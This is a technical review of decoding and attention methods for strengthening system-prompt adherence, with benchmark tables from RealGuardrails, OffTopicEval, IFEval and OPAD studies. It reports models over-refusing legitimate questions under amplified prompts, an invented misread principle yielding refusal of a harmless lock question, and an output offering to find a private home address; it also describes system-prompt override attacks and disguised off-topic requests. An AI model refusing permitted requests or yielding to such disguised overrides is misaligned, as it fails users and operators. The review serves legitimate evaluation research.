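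| Distractors | 81.3 (78.0–84.7) | 83.9 (80.8–87.1) | 42% | 14% |
| System-IFEval | 84.0 (80.6–87.2) | 85.1 (81.7–88.3) | 32% | 7% |
| Handwritten | 66.5 (60.7–72.4) | 68.2 (62.3–74.1) | 12% | 5% |
| TensorTrust | 77.8 (73.9–81.7) | 79.7 (75.9–83.4) | 13% | 9% |
| System-Rules | 85.3 (83.4–87.1) | 86.6 (84.7–88.4) | 5% | 9% |

All five pairs of intervals overlap, even with γ chosen separately for each test. At a fixed γ of 1.5, the changes range from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.1.

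Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance "may be amplifying mechanisms for enforcing system prompt precedence" that the model already has. If so, training could strengthen the same mechanisms directly, so that guidance adds little. A more mundane explanation is that the trained model already passed most of the cases that any method could fix.

Lack of room to improve is a plausible explanation for the result on the distractors, where the trained model's 81.3% nearly matched the 81.5% of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that did best among the commercial models tested. It is less plausible for the handwritten cases, where the trained model still failed a third of the time and o3-mini scored 83.3%. Guidance also eliminated a much smaller share of the remaining failures on the distractors and System-IFEval, and having fewer failures to fix wouldn't by itself reduce that share. But the failures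 that remain after training may be the hardest ones, so this comparison doesn't rule out lack of room as the explanation.

The preference pairs give some support to the idea that DPO and guidance share a mechanism. In 10,000 of them, the rejected answer responds to the same user but follows a different system prompt. In another 10,000, it responds to a version of the request with looser constraints. The baseline path in prompt contrast makes similar predictions, so DPO pushes the model away from roughly what guidance subtracts.

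The team also tested each stage of training separately. The table shows the percentage-point change each method made to the original model, compared with the corresponding unguided run.

| Test | Guidance, best γ | DPO only | Supervised fine-tuning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | +15.5 | +21.4 | −32.7 | +19.1 |
| System-IFEval | +10.6 | +10.8 | −1.9 | +17.6 |
| Handwritten | +5.8 | +24.7 | +3.3 | +19.6 |
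| TensorTrust | +5.6 | −8.6 | +21.6 | +23.0 |
| System-Rules | +1.7 | +3.1 | +23.8 | +28.3 |

DPO alone, like guidance, produced large gains on the distractors and System-IFEval and almost none on System-Rules. But DPO helped far more than guidance on the handwritten cases, and it made TensorTrust worse. Supervised fine-tuning had nearly the opposite pattern, with gains on the two tests where users attack the rules. Its training examples included 12,541 attempts to override a system prompt, each with a suitable response. The original model may have lacked the skill to resist such attempts, in which case guidance had nothing to amplify.

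Testing guidance on the model after supervised fine-tuning alone would help separate the two explanations. That model passed only 29.2% of distractor cases, so it had plenty of room to improve. The paper reports results with guidance only for the original model and the one trained in both stages.

In a later experiment, *DIAL* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small add-on network to match the model's guided predictions in a single run. This shows that training can reproduce the effect of guidance, but not that DPO teaches the same thing.

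The two stages of training also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.0% to 66.0%. The paper reports no MMLU score with guidance, so it's unclear which method harms general ability more.

### Raising attention to the system prompt

Split-softmax is meant to strengthen the system prompt within a single run of the model. A language model's attention heads are components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Each head spreads a total weight of one over those tokens. If the system prompt receives a share π of that weight, split-softmax raises the share to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total remains one. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.25 doubles to 0.5 and a share of 0.01 grows tenfold to 0.1, so the relative increase is larger when the system prompt's original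 share is smaller.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, designed the method for long conversations. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, they asked a test question and scored the answer with a program. The copies gradually followed their own system prompts less and began to follow each other's. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply between turns.

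They compared split-softmax with guidance and with repeating the system prompt before user messages, at settings that lowered each method's MMLU accuracy by about the same amount. Guidance worked very well in the first round, but its advantage didn't last. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later, though repetition also takes up space in the model's input. The comparison used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

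Guidance may have faded because both paths contain the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. If those replies are in French, the baseline path also predicts French, and if they have drifted into English, the prompted path becomes more likely to predict English too. Either way, the two predictions become more similar. Guidance still helped on the RealGuardrails distractors, which also include long conversations. The earlier turns there were scripted and strongly suggested another task, so the system prompt could still change the prediction a lot.

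Mu and colleagues tried split-softmax on their own tests, including versions that changed only some of the model's middle layers. They write that they "did not see much improvement" from any version, but they publish no scores, so a small gain or loss is possible.

Later work on attention has been more encouraging. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed amount B to the raw attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every head, which multiplies their weight by e^B before rescaling. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method matched or beat an ordinary prompt across 15 tasks, including emotional tone, toxicity and truthfulness. It also did at least as well as two other attention methods. Too large a boost makes the model neglect details in the user's message that it needs for a relevant answer. The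 study didn't compare the method with guidance.

### Asking the model to check its answer

The simplest alternative Mu and colleagues tried was to have the model edit its own answer to follow the system prompt better. With the original Llama model, this raised the pass rate from 61.9% to 69.8% on the distractors and from 66.2% to 70.4% on System-IFEval, and added about four points on the handwritten cases. But scores fell from 55.5% to 51.5% on TensorTrust and from 54.9% to 50.5% on System-Rules.

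Most of the losses came when the rules required the model to act. On TensorTrust, the share of users with the correct code who got access fell from 73.2% to 65.7%, while resistance to attacks fell by only about two points. The trained model showed a similar pattern, with correct-code access falling from 84.9% to 79.5%. Checking seems to have made the models less likely to act even when the rules told them to. Guidance avoided this overall loss on TensorTrust and gave larger gains on the distractors and System-IFEval.

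### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the RealGuardrails guidance test on a model released in 2025 or 2026. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) combines a contrast between system prompts with a trained scoring network, but uses older models and other benchmarks.

The closest test on newer models is in *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026). Its method removes the system prompt and the user's messages in turn, and measures how much each removal changes the next-token prediction. If the user's messages have more influence than the system prompt, the method subtracts the prediction made without the system prompt from the prediction made without the user's messages, and adds a scaled version of the difference to the model's ordinary scores. Plain guidance, by contrast, applies at every token and keeps the user's message in both of the predictions it compares.

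They tested it on IHEval, a benchmark that includes direct conflicts between system prompts and user instructions. On those conflicts, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 51.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 27.2% to 41.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 26.8% to 42.8% for Qwen3-8B. When the instructions agreed, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B also improved slightly, but Qwen3-8B fell from 85.2% to 80.4%.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to two models that others had trained to prioritize system prompts. One was a version of Qwen3-8B trained to reason about which instruction takes priority. Its accuracy on conflicts barely changed, from 49.7% to 50.4%, and a lack of room for improvement can't be the reason, since it still failed about half the cases. The other was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with each token labelled by its source, and the method raised its accuracy on conflicts from 19.7% to 45.8%. The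 method substantially helped only the model whose training had failed, which favours the view that contrast and successful training have much the same effect. The evidence is limited to these two models and a method that differs from plain guidance.

The original tests may now be too easy to reveal much about more capable models. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, in *IH-Challenge*. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break its rules, and programs checked the replies. The pass rate rose from 88% to 95% on the RealGuardrails distractors, from 82% to 89% on the handwritten cases, from 92% to 96% on System-IFEval and from 86% to 94% on TensorTrust attacks.

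They didn't test guidance. Even before this training, GPT-5-Mini scored far higher on the distractors, handwritten cases and System-IFEval than Llama 3.1 8B did with guidance, and had at most 18 points left to gain on any of them. Human testers who adapted their attacks to its replies were harder to resist. GPT-5-Mini withstood 63.8% of their attempts before training and 88.2% after it. Such attacks would therefore be a better test of whether guidance still helps a recent model.

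## A strength setting for the system prompt

A developer whose model follows its system prompt too loosely can usually only rewrite the prompt. Dong and colleagues propose a second control, the contrast strength α, which sets how strongly the prompt affects the output. Their baseline is a default system prompt. Sanchez and colleagues used nearly the same setup in their 2023 chatbot trial, but Dong and colleagues used newer models and included instructions that go against a model's training.

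The team ran Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5 at α = 0, 1 and 2, always taking the highest-scoring token. They don't describe a plausibility mask.

The models had to meet checkable constraints, refuse questions outside an assigned subject, adopt personas, imitate a strong or weak mathematics student, and write like a person of a given age. The table gives results for four of these tasks at α = 0 → 1 → 2. The persona score normally runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the average gap, in US school grades, between the text's reading level and the target level.

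| Model | IFEval, strict (%) | Persona score | Strong student, correct (%) | Weak student, correct (%) | Reading-level error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 → 65.0 → 60.3 | 0.60 → 0.71 → 0.73 | 91.0 → 89.5 → 83.0 | 88.0 → 46.5 → 30.0 | 2.8 → 2.2 → 2.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 → 68.0 → 61.0 | 0.69 → 0.76 → 0.80 | 92.5 → 90.0 → 75.5 | 91.0 → 31.5 → 11.0 | 3.4 → 2.1 → 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 → 70.4 → 65.6 | 0.76 → 0.80 → 0.83 | 95.0 → 96.5 → 83.0 | 94.5 → 44.5 → 21.5 | 2.7 → 2.4 → 2.5 |
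| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 → 80.3 → 76.7 | 0.76 → 0.82 → 0.87 | 83.5 → 75.5 → 65.5 | 43.0 → 12.5 → 12.5 | 1.7 → 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 78.9 → 81.5 → 73.9 | 0.83 → 0.88 → 0.91 | 89.0 → 88.0 → 81.5 | 19.0 → 13.0 → 10.5 | 3.1 → 2.7 → 2.6 |

### Checkable constraints

Like Mu and colleagues, Dong and colleagues moved IFEval's constraints into the system prompt, using GPT-4o to split each message. In one case, the system prompt bans commas and requires at least 300 words and three highlighted section titles, and the user asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page. The move by itself changed scores by at most 0.3 points, so the gains at α = 1 come from the contrast. (Mu and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 8B lose 11 points from a similar move. Their prompts were worded differently, which may be why.)

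All five models improved at α = 1. At α = 2, Llama kept part of its gain and the other four scored below their ordinary level. The average gain at α = 1 is 5.2 points in the paper's text but 3.1 in its table. More than half of the total gain came from Llama, which improved by 8.5 points, while the other four models gained 1.7 on average. According to the paper's text, models with lower ordinary scores benefited most, but the two lowest scorers, Qwen-2.5-7B and 14B, gained least. The Llama result has independent support, since Mu and colleagues found a best gain of 10.6 points for the same model on their own version of the test.

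The team also tried five wordings of the system prompt on one model, apparently Qwen-2.5-7B, because one set of scores matches its row in the main results. Without contrast, strict accuracy ranged from about 57% to 64%. With contrast at α = 1, it ranged from 65% to 69%. Every wording with contrast beat the best wording without it, though by as little as 1.2 points. This is fair evidence that contrast makes the exact phrasing matter less, at least for this model and task.

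The paper's text reports gains of 5.4 to 7.2 points, but its table shows a wider spread of 1.2, 4.4, 4.6, 8.0 and 11.6. The wording that gained least is the only one that starts with the constraints. The others open with a sentence such as "You are a helpful assistant," which is so similar to the default prompt that most of its effect cancels out. For the wording without that sentence, contrast also amplifies the effect of omitting it, which may have reduced the gain.

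### Refusing off-topic questions

The refusal task comes from Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs. BankHelper, for example, may explain how to check a balance or activate a card, and must answer any other request with a fixed apology that begins "I am sorry, I am BankHelper."

Each assistant receives legitimate questions that fall within its job, plain off-topic questions, and disguised off-topic questions. The plain off-topic questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To make the disguised ones, a Llama 70B model rewrote the MMLU questions as routine work for the assistant, for instance by presenting the answer options as a dropdown menu or a set of ticket labels and adding that a refusal would break an audit. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for legitimate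 questions and the average of the two refusal rates, so it stays low if either number is low.

Dong and colleagues sampled 50 legitimate and 50 off-topic questions for each assistant. These are their results with the default prompt on the baseline path, again at α = 0 → 1 → 2.

| Model | Legitimate, accepted (%) | Plain off-topic, refused (%) | Disguised, refused (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
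| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 36.5 → 25.1 | 65.5 → 76.2 → 86.0 | 35.1 → 43.8 → 62.2 | 51.8 → 45.4 → 37.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8 → 83.8 → 75.0 | 33.1 → 46.5 → 59.2 | 44.7 → 56.5 → 67.3 | 54.1 → 63.8 → 68.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4 → 79.9 → 73.1 | 51.9 → 61.3 → 78.6 | 17.7 → 36.9 → 43.2 | 50.2 → 60.8 → 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 → 72.5 → 43.9 | 17.9 → 60.6 → 80.7 | 1.4 → 15.4 → 30.4 | 17.6 → 49.9 → 49.0 |
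| Olmo 3.1 32B | 80.3 → 66.0 → 61.0 | 50.3 → 75.5 → 77.2 | 13.5 → 22.5 → 29.9 | 45.7 → 56.2 → 57.1 |

Acceptance of legitimate questions fell in all five models, although the paper describes it as stable or rising. At α = 2, Llama refused more than half of these questions. Llama, Qwen-2.5-7B and Olmo also refused legitimate questions more often than disguised ones at both strengths. For these models, much of the effect was that they became more likely to refuse any question. Some of this is not visible in the overall score. Llama's score is about the same at α = 1 and α = 2, although its acceptance rate differs by 29 points.

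A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a customer asks BankHelper an ordinary banking question. Because its prompt contains a ready-made apology, the model gives an apology a 5% chance of opening the reply, compared with 0.1% under the default prompt. Ordinary generation takes the likelier opening, so it would always answer the question. At α = 1, the apology's weight is 0.05²/0.001 = 2.5 and the answer's is 0.95²/0.999 = 0.90, so the model apologizes. The mask that Mu and colleagues used would have blocked the apology here, because its 5% chance is less than a tenth of the answer's 95%. It is unknown how many legitimate answers a mask would have saved in the actual test.

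### Subtracting an "overly helpful" assistant

The team then replaced the default prompt with a negative one describing an "overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of your role." This table compares ordinary generation with the negative prompt at α = 3, the highest strength they tried.

| Model | Legitimate, accepted (%) | Plain off-topic, refused (%) | Disguised, refused (%) | Overall score |
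|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 78.4 | 65.5 → 53.4 | 35.1 → 26.5 | 51.8 → 52.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8 → 93.8 | 33.1 → 50.4 | 44.7 → 34.7 | 54.1 → 58.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4 → 93.6 | 51.9 → 67.0 | 17.7 → 14.6 | 50.2 → 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 → 96.2 | 17.9 → 62.8 | 1.4 → 4.8 | 17.6 → 50.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 80.3 → 94.4 | 50.3 → 54.6 | 13.5 → 12.7 | 45.7 → 49.6 |

The abstract's 45-point gain in refusals is Llama's result in this table. With the default prompt at α = 1, Llama refused about as many plain off-topic questions (60.6%) but accepted only 72.5% of legitimate ones, compared with 96.2% here. In the other four models, acceptance rose above its ordinary level.

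The negative prompt reduced refusals of disguised questions in four models and raised them by less than four points in Llama, according to Dong and colleagues' own figures. Yet they write that it is particularly useful against these questions because it targets the failure directly. The default prompt had raised refusals of them in all five models, but this disadvantaged legitimate users.

It isn't obvious why subtracting an overly helpful assistant should make a model accept more legitimate questions, since such an assistant would answer those too. An earlier experiment by Lei and colleagues may help explain this. They inverted each assistant's prompt, telling the model to refuse questions within its job and accept questions outside it. Dong and colleagues say their negative prompts came from OffTopicEval. If they used the inverted prompts, contrast would have pushed the models towards answering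 anything that looks like the assistant's normal work. The models would then accept more legitimate questions and more disguised ones, which is roughly what happened.

Lei and colleagues also used their inverted prompts for activation steering, which adds the difference between two prompts' effects to the model's internal state instead of its output scores. They tested three models, each in two assistant roles, and refusals of disguised questions rose in all six cases. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate as BankHelper rose from 24.2% to 45.2%. These gains are probably too high, because the researchers reported the best results from a search over many layers and strengths. For one model the best strength was negative, so it did better when pushed towards the inverted prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the method.

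They had more success with an alternative that needs only one run of the model. After the user's question, they added an instruction to forget the preceding text, focus on the system prompt and decide whether to answer or refuse. The share of disguised questions that Llama 3.3 70B refused rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, and it still accepted 98.3% of legitimate ones. Some of the gain may come from making the model state its decision first. But with Gemma 3 27B, the same instruction reduced acceptance of legitimate questions from 73.7% to 37.1%. Dong and colleagues did not compare this kind of reminder with contrast.

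The content of the system prompt also strongly affects refusals. Llama 3.3 70B refused 18.4% of plain off-topic questions with only the first of its prompt's eight sections, 84.6% with six sections, and 70.7% with all eight.

The strongest commercial models of 2025 did far better than any of the models tested with contrast. Without any special method, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted 99.8% of legitimate questions and refused about 95% of off-topic questions, both plain and disguised. GPT-5 refused 98.4% of plain off-topic questions but only 63.4% of disguised ones. Lei and colleagues could still get off-topic answers from both models by disguising a question further.

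### Adopting personas

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), Miehling, Desmond and colleagues built the persona test from short first-person statements about traits such as agreeableness. They put one or more of these statements in the system prompt as principles for the model to follow, for example "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." They then ask the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait, and it answers yes or no.

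Dong and colleagues push each trait in both directions and measure how far the model's answers move from its ordinary ones towards each extreme, as a fraction of the full range. The persona score they use adds the movement in the two directions, averaged over 32 traits. A score of 0 means the prompt has no net effect, and a score of 1 means the model always answers as the persona would.

In the main table, which covers prompts with a single statement, contrast at α = 2 raised the score in every model, by 0.07 to 0.13. Five statements without contrast scored higher than one statement at α = 2 in all five models (0.85 against 0.73 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.93 against 0.91 for Olmo), although Dong and colleagues conclude that contrast lets one statement substitute for several. When the developer can think of four more statements, adding them takes less compute than running the model twice. Using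 contrast with five statements raised the score by another 0.02 to 0.06.

The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives different figures. Qwen-2.5-7B rises from 0.77 to 0.82 in the appendix, a gain of 0.05 compared with 0.13 in the main table. Llama reaches 1.01 there, above the stated maximum. Contrast helps in both sets of figures.

Miehling and colleagues caution that a model's yes-or-no answers may not match what it does in free text, and they note that they did not study caricature. Both limits matter more with contrast, which favours whatever most distinguishes the persona from an ordinary assistant. Contrast could make a mildly disagreeable persona belligerent, and the score would still rise.

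### Imitating a weak student

A simulated student who makes mistakes can help train teachers, or help pupils who learn by correcting someone else. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, asked models to solve school word problems from GSM8K, a standard mathematics benchmark, as either a strong or a weak student. The prompt describes a weak student who makes careless errors, counts on fingers, second-guesses and gets frustrated, and it asks for realistic mistakes. Many models scored about the same in both roles. OpenAI's o1 got 99% right in each. Llama 3.1 8B changed more, scoring 46.3% as the weak student and 78.0% as the strong one.

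Contrast had its largest effect on this task. Without it, Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91% of the problems when playing a weak student. With it, the model solved 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. But its score as a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%, so some of the weak student's failures may come from damage to the model rather than obedience to the prompt.

The strong student's score roughly measures the general damage, because its prompt contains no instruction to make errors. At α = 1, the three Qwen models lost between 41 and 60 points as weak students, while their scores as strong students moved by at most 2.5. General damage can't explain a difference that large, so most of the drop must come from the instructions in the weak student's prompt. Raising α from 1 to 2 looks worse. Qwen-2.5-14B lost another 20.5 points as the weak student and 14.5 as the strong one. Llama's score stayed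 at 12.5% as the weak student but fell ten more points as the strong one, so the extra strength did damage with no measured benefit.

If damage reduced both roles' scores in the same proportion, it would lower the score of Qwen-2.5-14B's weak student from 91% to about 74% at α = 2, and the remaining 63 points of the fall would be due to the instruction. This estimate probably understates the damage. The strong student's prompt describes roughly what a default assistant does anyway, so there is little difference to amplify. The weak student's prompt changes the prediction more, so the same α distorts the text more.

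Even if the instruction caused the errors, a weak student might not make them. The benchmark counts any wrong final answer as a success for the weak student, so a model that wrote gibberish would get a perfect score. The prompt describes someone who scores below average, and failing 89% of school word problems is much worse than that. Reading the wrong answers would help show whether they resemble a weak student's mistakes, but the paper reports only accuracy.

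Senthil Kumar and colleagues warned against relying on accuracy alone. They also had GPT-4o rate how clearly the reasoning of the two students differed, on a scale from 1 to 3, and its ratings correlated well with human ones (0.77). o1 scored 2.7 despite getting nearly everything right. It could hesitate and make mistakes like a weak student, then correct itself before the final answer. Accuracy can therefore fail to show that a model is following its prompt, and it can also make a damaged model look obedient.

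Later work on simulated students sets a higher standard. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) requires mistakes to be consistent and traceable to a stated gap in knowledge. For example, a pupil who forgets to carry should get 38 + 47 wrong and 31 + 42 right. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) likewise warns that "surface-level degradation" is not enough to show that a simulation is faithful. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters consistently failed to maintain a misconception faithfully, which an accuracy test would not reveal.

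The underlying problem persists in better models. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared prompted models with real pupils, who averaged 68.7% on a reading test. The models scored close to 100%, and more capable models matched the pupils less well. Contrast could lower such scores, but the target would be an average of 68.7% with a realistic spread between pupils, so lowering them too far would also be a failure.

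A control experiment could test more directly whether accuracy falls because the model obeys the prompt or because amplification damages its output. *DoubtLess* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, amplifies the difference between a "brief" and a "verbose" prompt. It allows only tokens in the main model's most probable set, and the study includes a control with a random target. A similar control for the weak student would amplify an unrelated difference of the same size. If accuracy fell as far, the original drop would have little to do with imitating a student.

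Other methods can produce deliberate failure with fewer side effects, at least in some models. When Senthil Kumar and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check its answer against the persona and revise it, the weak student's accuracy dropped from 74% to 27%, while the strong student's stayed at 97.7%. The same step had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B. *PS²* (2026) instead trains a model to make coherent conceptual and procedural errors, and uses it as the reference for low ability. This moves the simulation towards a specific kind of error, whereas contrast with a default prompt only moves it away from competence.

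### Writing for a given age

For the last task, the system prompt tells the model that it is 6, 12, 18 or 25 years old and should stay within the knowledge of someone that age. Dong and colleagues scored the text with two readability formulas, which estimate a school grade from sentence and word length. They report that contrast cuts the error by nearly 50%. This holds for the fog index, where the average error fell from 3.7 grades to 1.9 at α = 2. The average reduction was about a quarter for the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, the formula shown in the main table.

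Neither formula measures knowledge, so a simulated six-year-old's answer would still score as simple writing if it gave the exact melting point of iron in a short sentence.

The appendix shows that contrast can also push a model past its target. With one of two prompts for an 18-year-old persona, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote at grade 12.1 without contrast and grade 8.4 at α = 2, against a target of grade 12. All five models ended up between 1.6 and 3.6 grades too low on this prompt, although four of them had started within 0.7 of the target. When playing a six-year-old, Qwen-2.5-7B still wrote more than three grades above the target. Contrast makes the text simpler whenever the persona's writing is simpler than the default assistant's, even if the prompt alone has already changed it enough.

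### How high to set it

Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1 and raising it for prompts that conflict more with being a helpful, capable and neutral assistant. They base this on their finding that IFEval scores peak at moderate strengths, while the other tasks usually do best at higher ones.

But the tasks also differ in how they are scored. The scoring doesn't penalize a weak student for being too weak or a persona for being too extreme, so more contrast tends to look better on those tests. The two tests that penalize excess give mixed results. On off-topic questions with the default prompt, the best overall score came at α = 0 for Qwen-2.5-7B, at α = 1 for Llama and at α = 2 for the other three models. The Flesch–Kincaid error was lowest at α = 1 for Qwen-2.5-32B and at α = 2 for the rest.

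How well a model already follows the prompt seems to matter at least as much as how strongly the prompt conflicts with its training. Olmo's weak student solved only 19% of the problems without contrast, while Qwen-2.5-32B's solved 94.5% under the same instruction. A fairer test of the rule would vary the conflict within one task and score every version the same way.

The recommended range is also unsafe for some prompts. With the default baseline, setting α = 1 made Llama stop answering about a quarter of legitimate questions. A developer would need to test each setting on both ordinary requests and the ones the prompt is meant to change. With a negative prompt, they would also need to test disguised requests.

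## Following written principles and stated preferences

A principle such as avoiding factual inaccuracies is less exact than a word limit or an assigned persona, so the model has to work out what the principle requires in each case. Amplifying the prompt's effect also amplifies the model's interpretation, whether or not it is correct.

### The reasoning behind OPAD

*On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses contrast to match a model's output to human preferences without training it. The method, OPAD, runs the model with and without a written principle and treats the difference between the two predictions as a reward for each token. OPAD assumes that the model already knows enough to answer well but only partly follows the principle when prompted.

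Ideally, the method would bring the model's answers as close as possible to the ones people prefer. OPAD has no preference data while it generates text, so it can't measure that distance. It uses the distance between the model's two predictions as a substitute. The measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate:

D(A‖B) = Σ A log(A / B)

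Let P be the model's distribution over answers without the principle, P_c its distribution with the principle, and P_data the distribution of answers people prefer. Zhu and colleagues' central proposition is that making D(P_c‖P) larger is a substitute for making D(P_data‖P_c) smaller, under three conditions:

1. Without the principle, the model matches people's preferences poorly.
2. The principle fits those preferences well.
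3. The model without the principle gives some probability to everything it might write with the principle.

The proof is a paragraph of prose. Its argument is that P is far from what people want and the principle pulls P_c towards what they want, so moving away from P should help. But P_c can move away from P in many ways. Taken literally, maximizing D(P_c‖P) means always giving the answer that is least likely under the ordinary model, and the resulting distribution still meets the third condition.

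OPAD avoids this extreme in its next step. It sets a token's reward r to log(p_prompted / p_baseline), then looks for the distribution that earns a high reward without moving far from the prompted prediction. A constant β sets the penalty for moving. The solution is

p_guided ∝ p_prompted × exp(r / β) = p_prompted × (p_prompted / p_baseline)^(1/β)

This is prompt contrast with α = 1/β.

The published reward also includes the log-ratio of the previous token. The model has already chosen that token, so the term multiplies every candidate's weight by the same amount and cancels when the weights are rescaled. Yet Zhu and colleagues report that including it raised Mistral-7B's win rate against ordinary prompting from 30.3% to 38.3%. The formula can't produce that difference, so the software may compute something other than the published formula.

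### When the model misreads a principle

Under one of the principles in the OPAD experiments, the model should not answer requests that pose "potential security concerns" and should add background information that helps the user. Suppose a user asks how to replace the lock on their own front door. Most people would want instructions with some background. A model might give them, or it might apply "security concerns" to anything about locks and refuse. The percentages below are invented.

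| Reply | What people prefer | No principle | Principle understood | Understood, α = 1 | Principle misread | Misread, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with background | 80 | 10 | 50 | 87 | 10 | 1 |
| Bare instructions | 15 | 85 | 40 | 7 | 30 | 1 |
| Refusal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 60 | 97 |

All three conditions hold in both cases: the model without the principle matches people's preferences poorly, the text of the principle fits them, and every reply has some probability. But the misreading produces a larger divergence between the two predictions (1.18) than the correct reading does (0.57). It also leaves the model further from people's preferences (1.44) than having no principle does (1.40). Contrast improves the results under the correct reading, but under the misreading it makes the model almost certain to refuse.

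The second condition would exclude this case if it required the model's behaviour under the principle, and not just the text, to fit people's preferences. But it would then assume most of what the proposition is supposed to show.

### OPAD's results

Zhu and colleagues tested general principles, which covered helpful and harmless dialogue and summarizing posts, and personal principles, which set a style or role, such as a poet, a corporate manager or a talk-show host. They used α = 1 for the general principles and α = 0.5 for the personal ones. For each test, a judge model compared 400 pairs of answers and could declare a tie.

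With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, OPAD beat ordinary prompting with the same principle on dialogue, winning 35.8% of comparisons and losing 23.5% for Vicuna-7B, and winning 38.3% and losing 22.3% for Mistral-7B. Its lead on summaries was smaller, at 34.8% to 26.3% for Vicuna-7B and 38.8% to 31.0% for Mistral-7B. A cheaper judge, Llama 3 70B, compared the two methods on more models. The table shows how often OPAD won and lost.

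| Model | Dialogue: won / lost (%) | Roles: won / lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 32.5 / 24.8 | 30.3 / 22.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.5 / 27.5 | 56.0 / 7.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.8 / 25.3 | 46.5 / 15.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.5 / 27.3 | 39.5 / 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.8 / 14.0 | 40.8 / 12.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0 / 7.3 | 24.5 / 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 / 16.5 | 35.0 / 15.0 |

OPAD won more often than it lost in every row, though its lead with Llama 3.1 8B on dialogue is small enough to be due to chance. Most models gained more on roles. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the first condition, because instruction tuning had already taught the models general preferences such as helpfulness, but not personal ones. A simpler explanation is that a role changes the model's predictions more than a reminder to be helpful does, so the combination rule has a larger difference to amplify.

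The derivation seems to add little. One comparison method was an older form of contrast that, as the paper writes it, subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms. On roles, OPAD clearly beat this method with two of the seven models and roughly tied with it on the other five. In two of four tests, OPAD also lost to a method that generates 16 answers and keeps the one a trained scoring model rates highest.

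These comparisons measure whether an answer fits the principle, a narrower question than whether people prefer it. For dialogue, the judge's instructions restate the principle almost point by point, and for roles, the judge decides only which answer suits the role better. Some wins may also have little to do with the principle. In both published role examples, the ordinary prompted answer gets stuck repeating itself, so almost any coherent reply would have beaten it.

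In another published example, contrast strengthens instructions that conflict. A user asks for a company chairman's home phone number or email address. Under the dialogue principle, the model should refuse requests that raise security concerns, add background information, and keep trying if the user's problem is still unsolved. With ordinary prompting, the model gives a short refusal that mentions privacy. With OPAD, it also refuses, but then adds a short biography labelled "Background information" and offers to help find the chairman's home address if the user can supply more details. Zhu and colleagues present this as better compliance. The answer does follow more of the instructions, but the offer to find the address undermines the instruction to refuse, which matters most here.

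Too much contrast also made the roles worse. In a test that appears to compare OPAD with ordinary prompting on Vicuna-7B, OPAD won 55.5% and lost 7.3% at α = 0.5. It won 57.0% and lost 18.8% at α = 1, but won only 39.0% and lost 48.8% at α = 2. The researchers warn that strict adherence can lead to "formulaic or rigid outputs".

### Adding a trained scorer

Contrast has no independent measure of whether a token fits an instruction, so SyRuP adds one. Kim and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small network to score each candidate token against the system prompt. The network reads the system prompt separately from the user's message and the answer so far, so a long conversation can't displace the prompt from its input.

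It learns from about 65,000 pairs of answers to the same request. One answer in each pair follows the given system prompt, and the other follows a different one. The rejected answer is usually reasonable in itself, so the network has to learn which answer suits which prompt. During generation, SyRuP takes the ten tokens the model finds most likely and picks the one with the highest total of

z_prompted + 0.05 × scorer's rating + 2 × (z_prompted − z_baseline)

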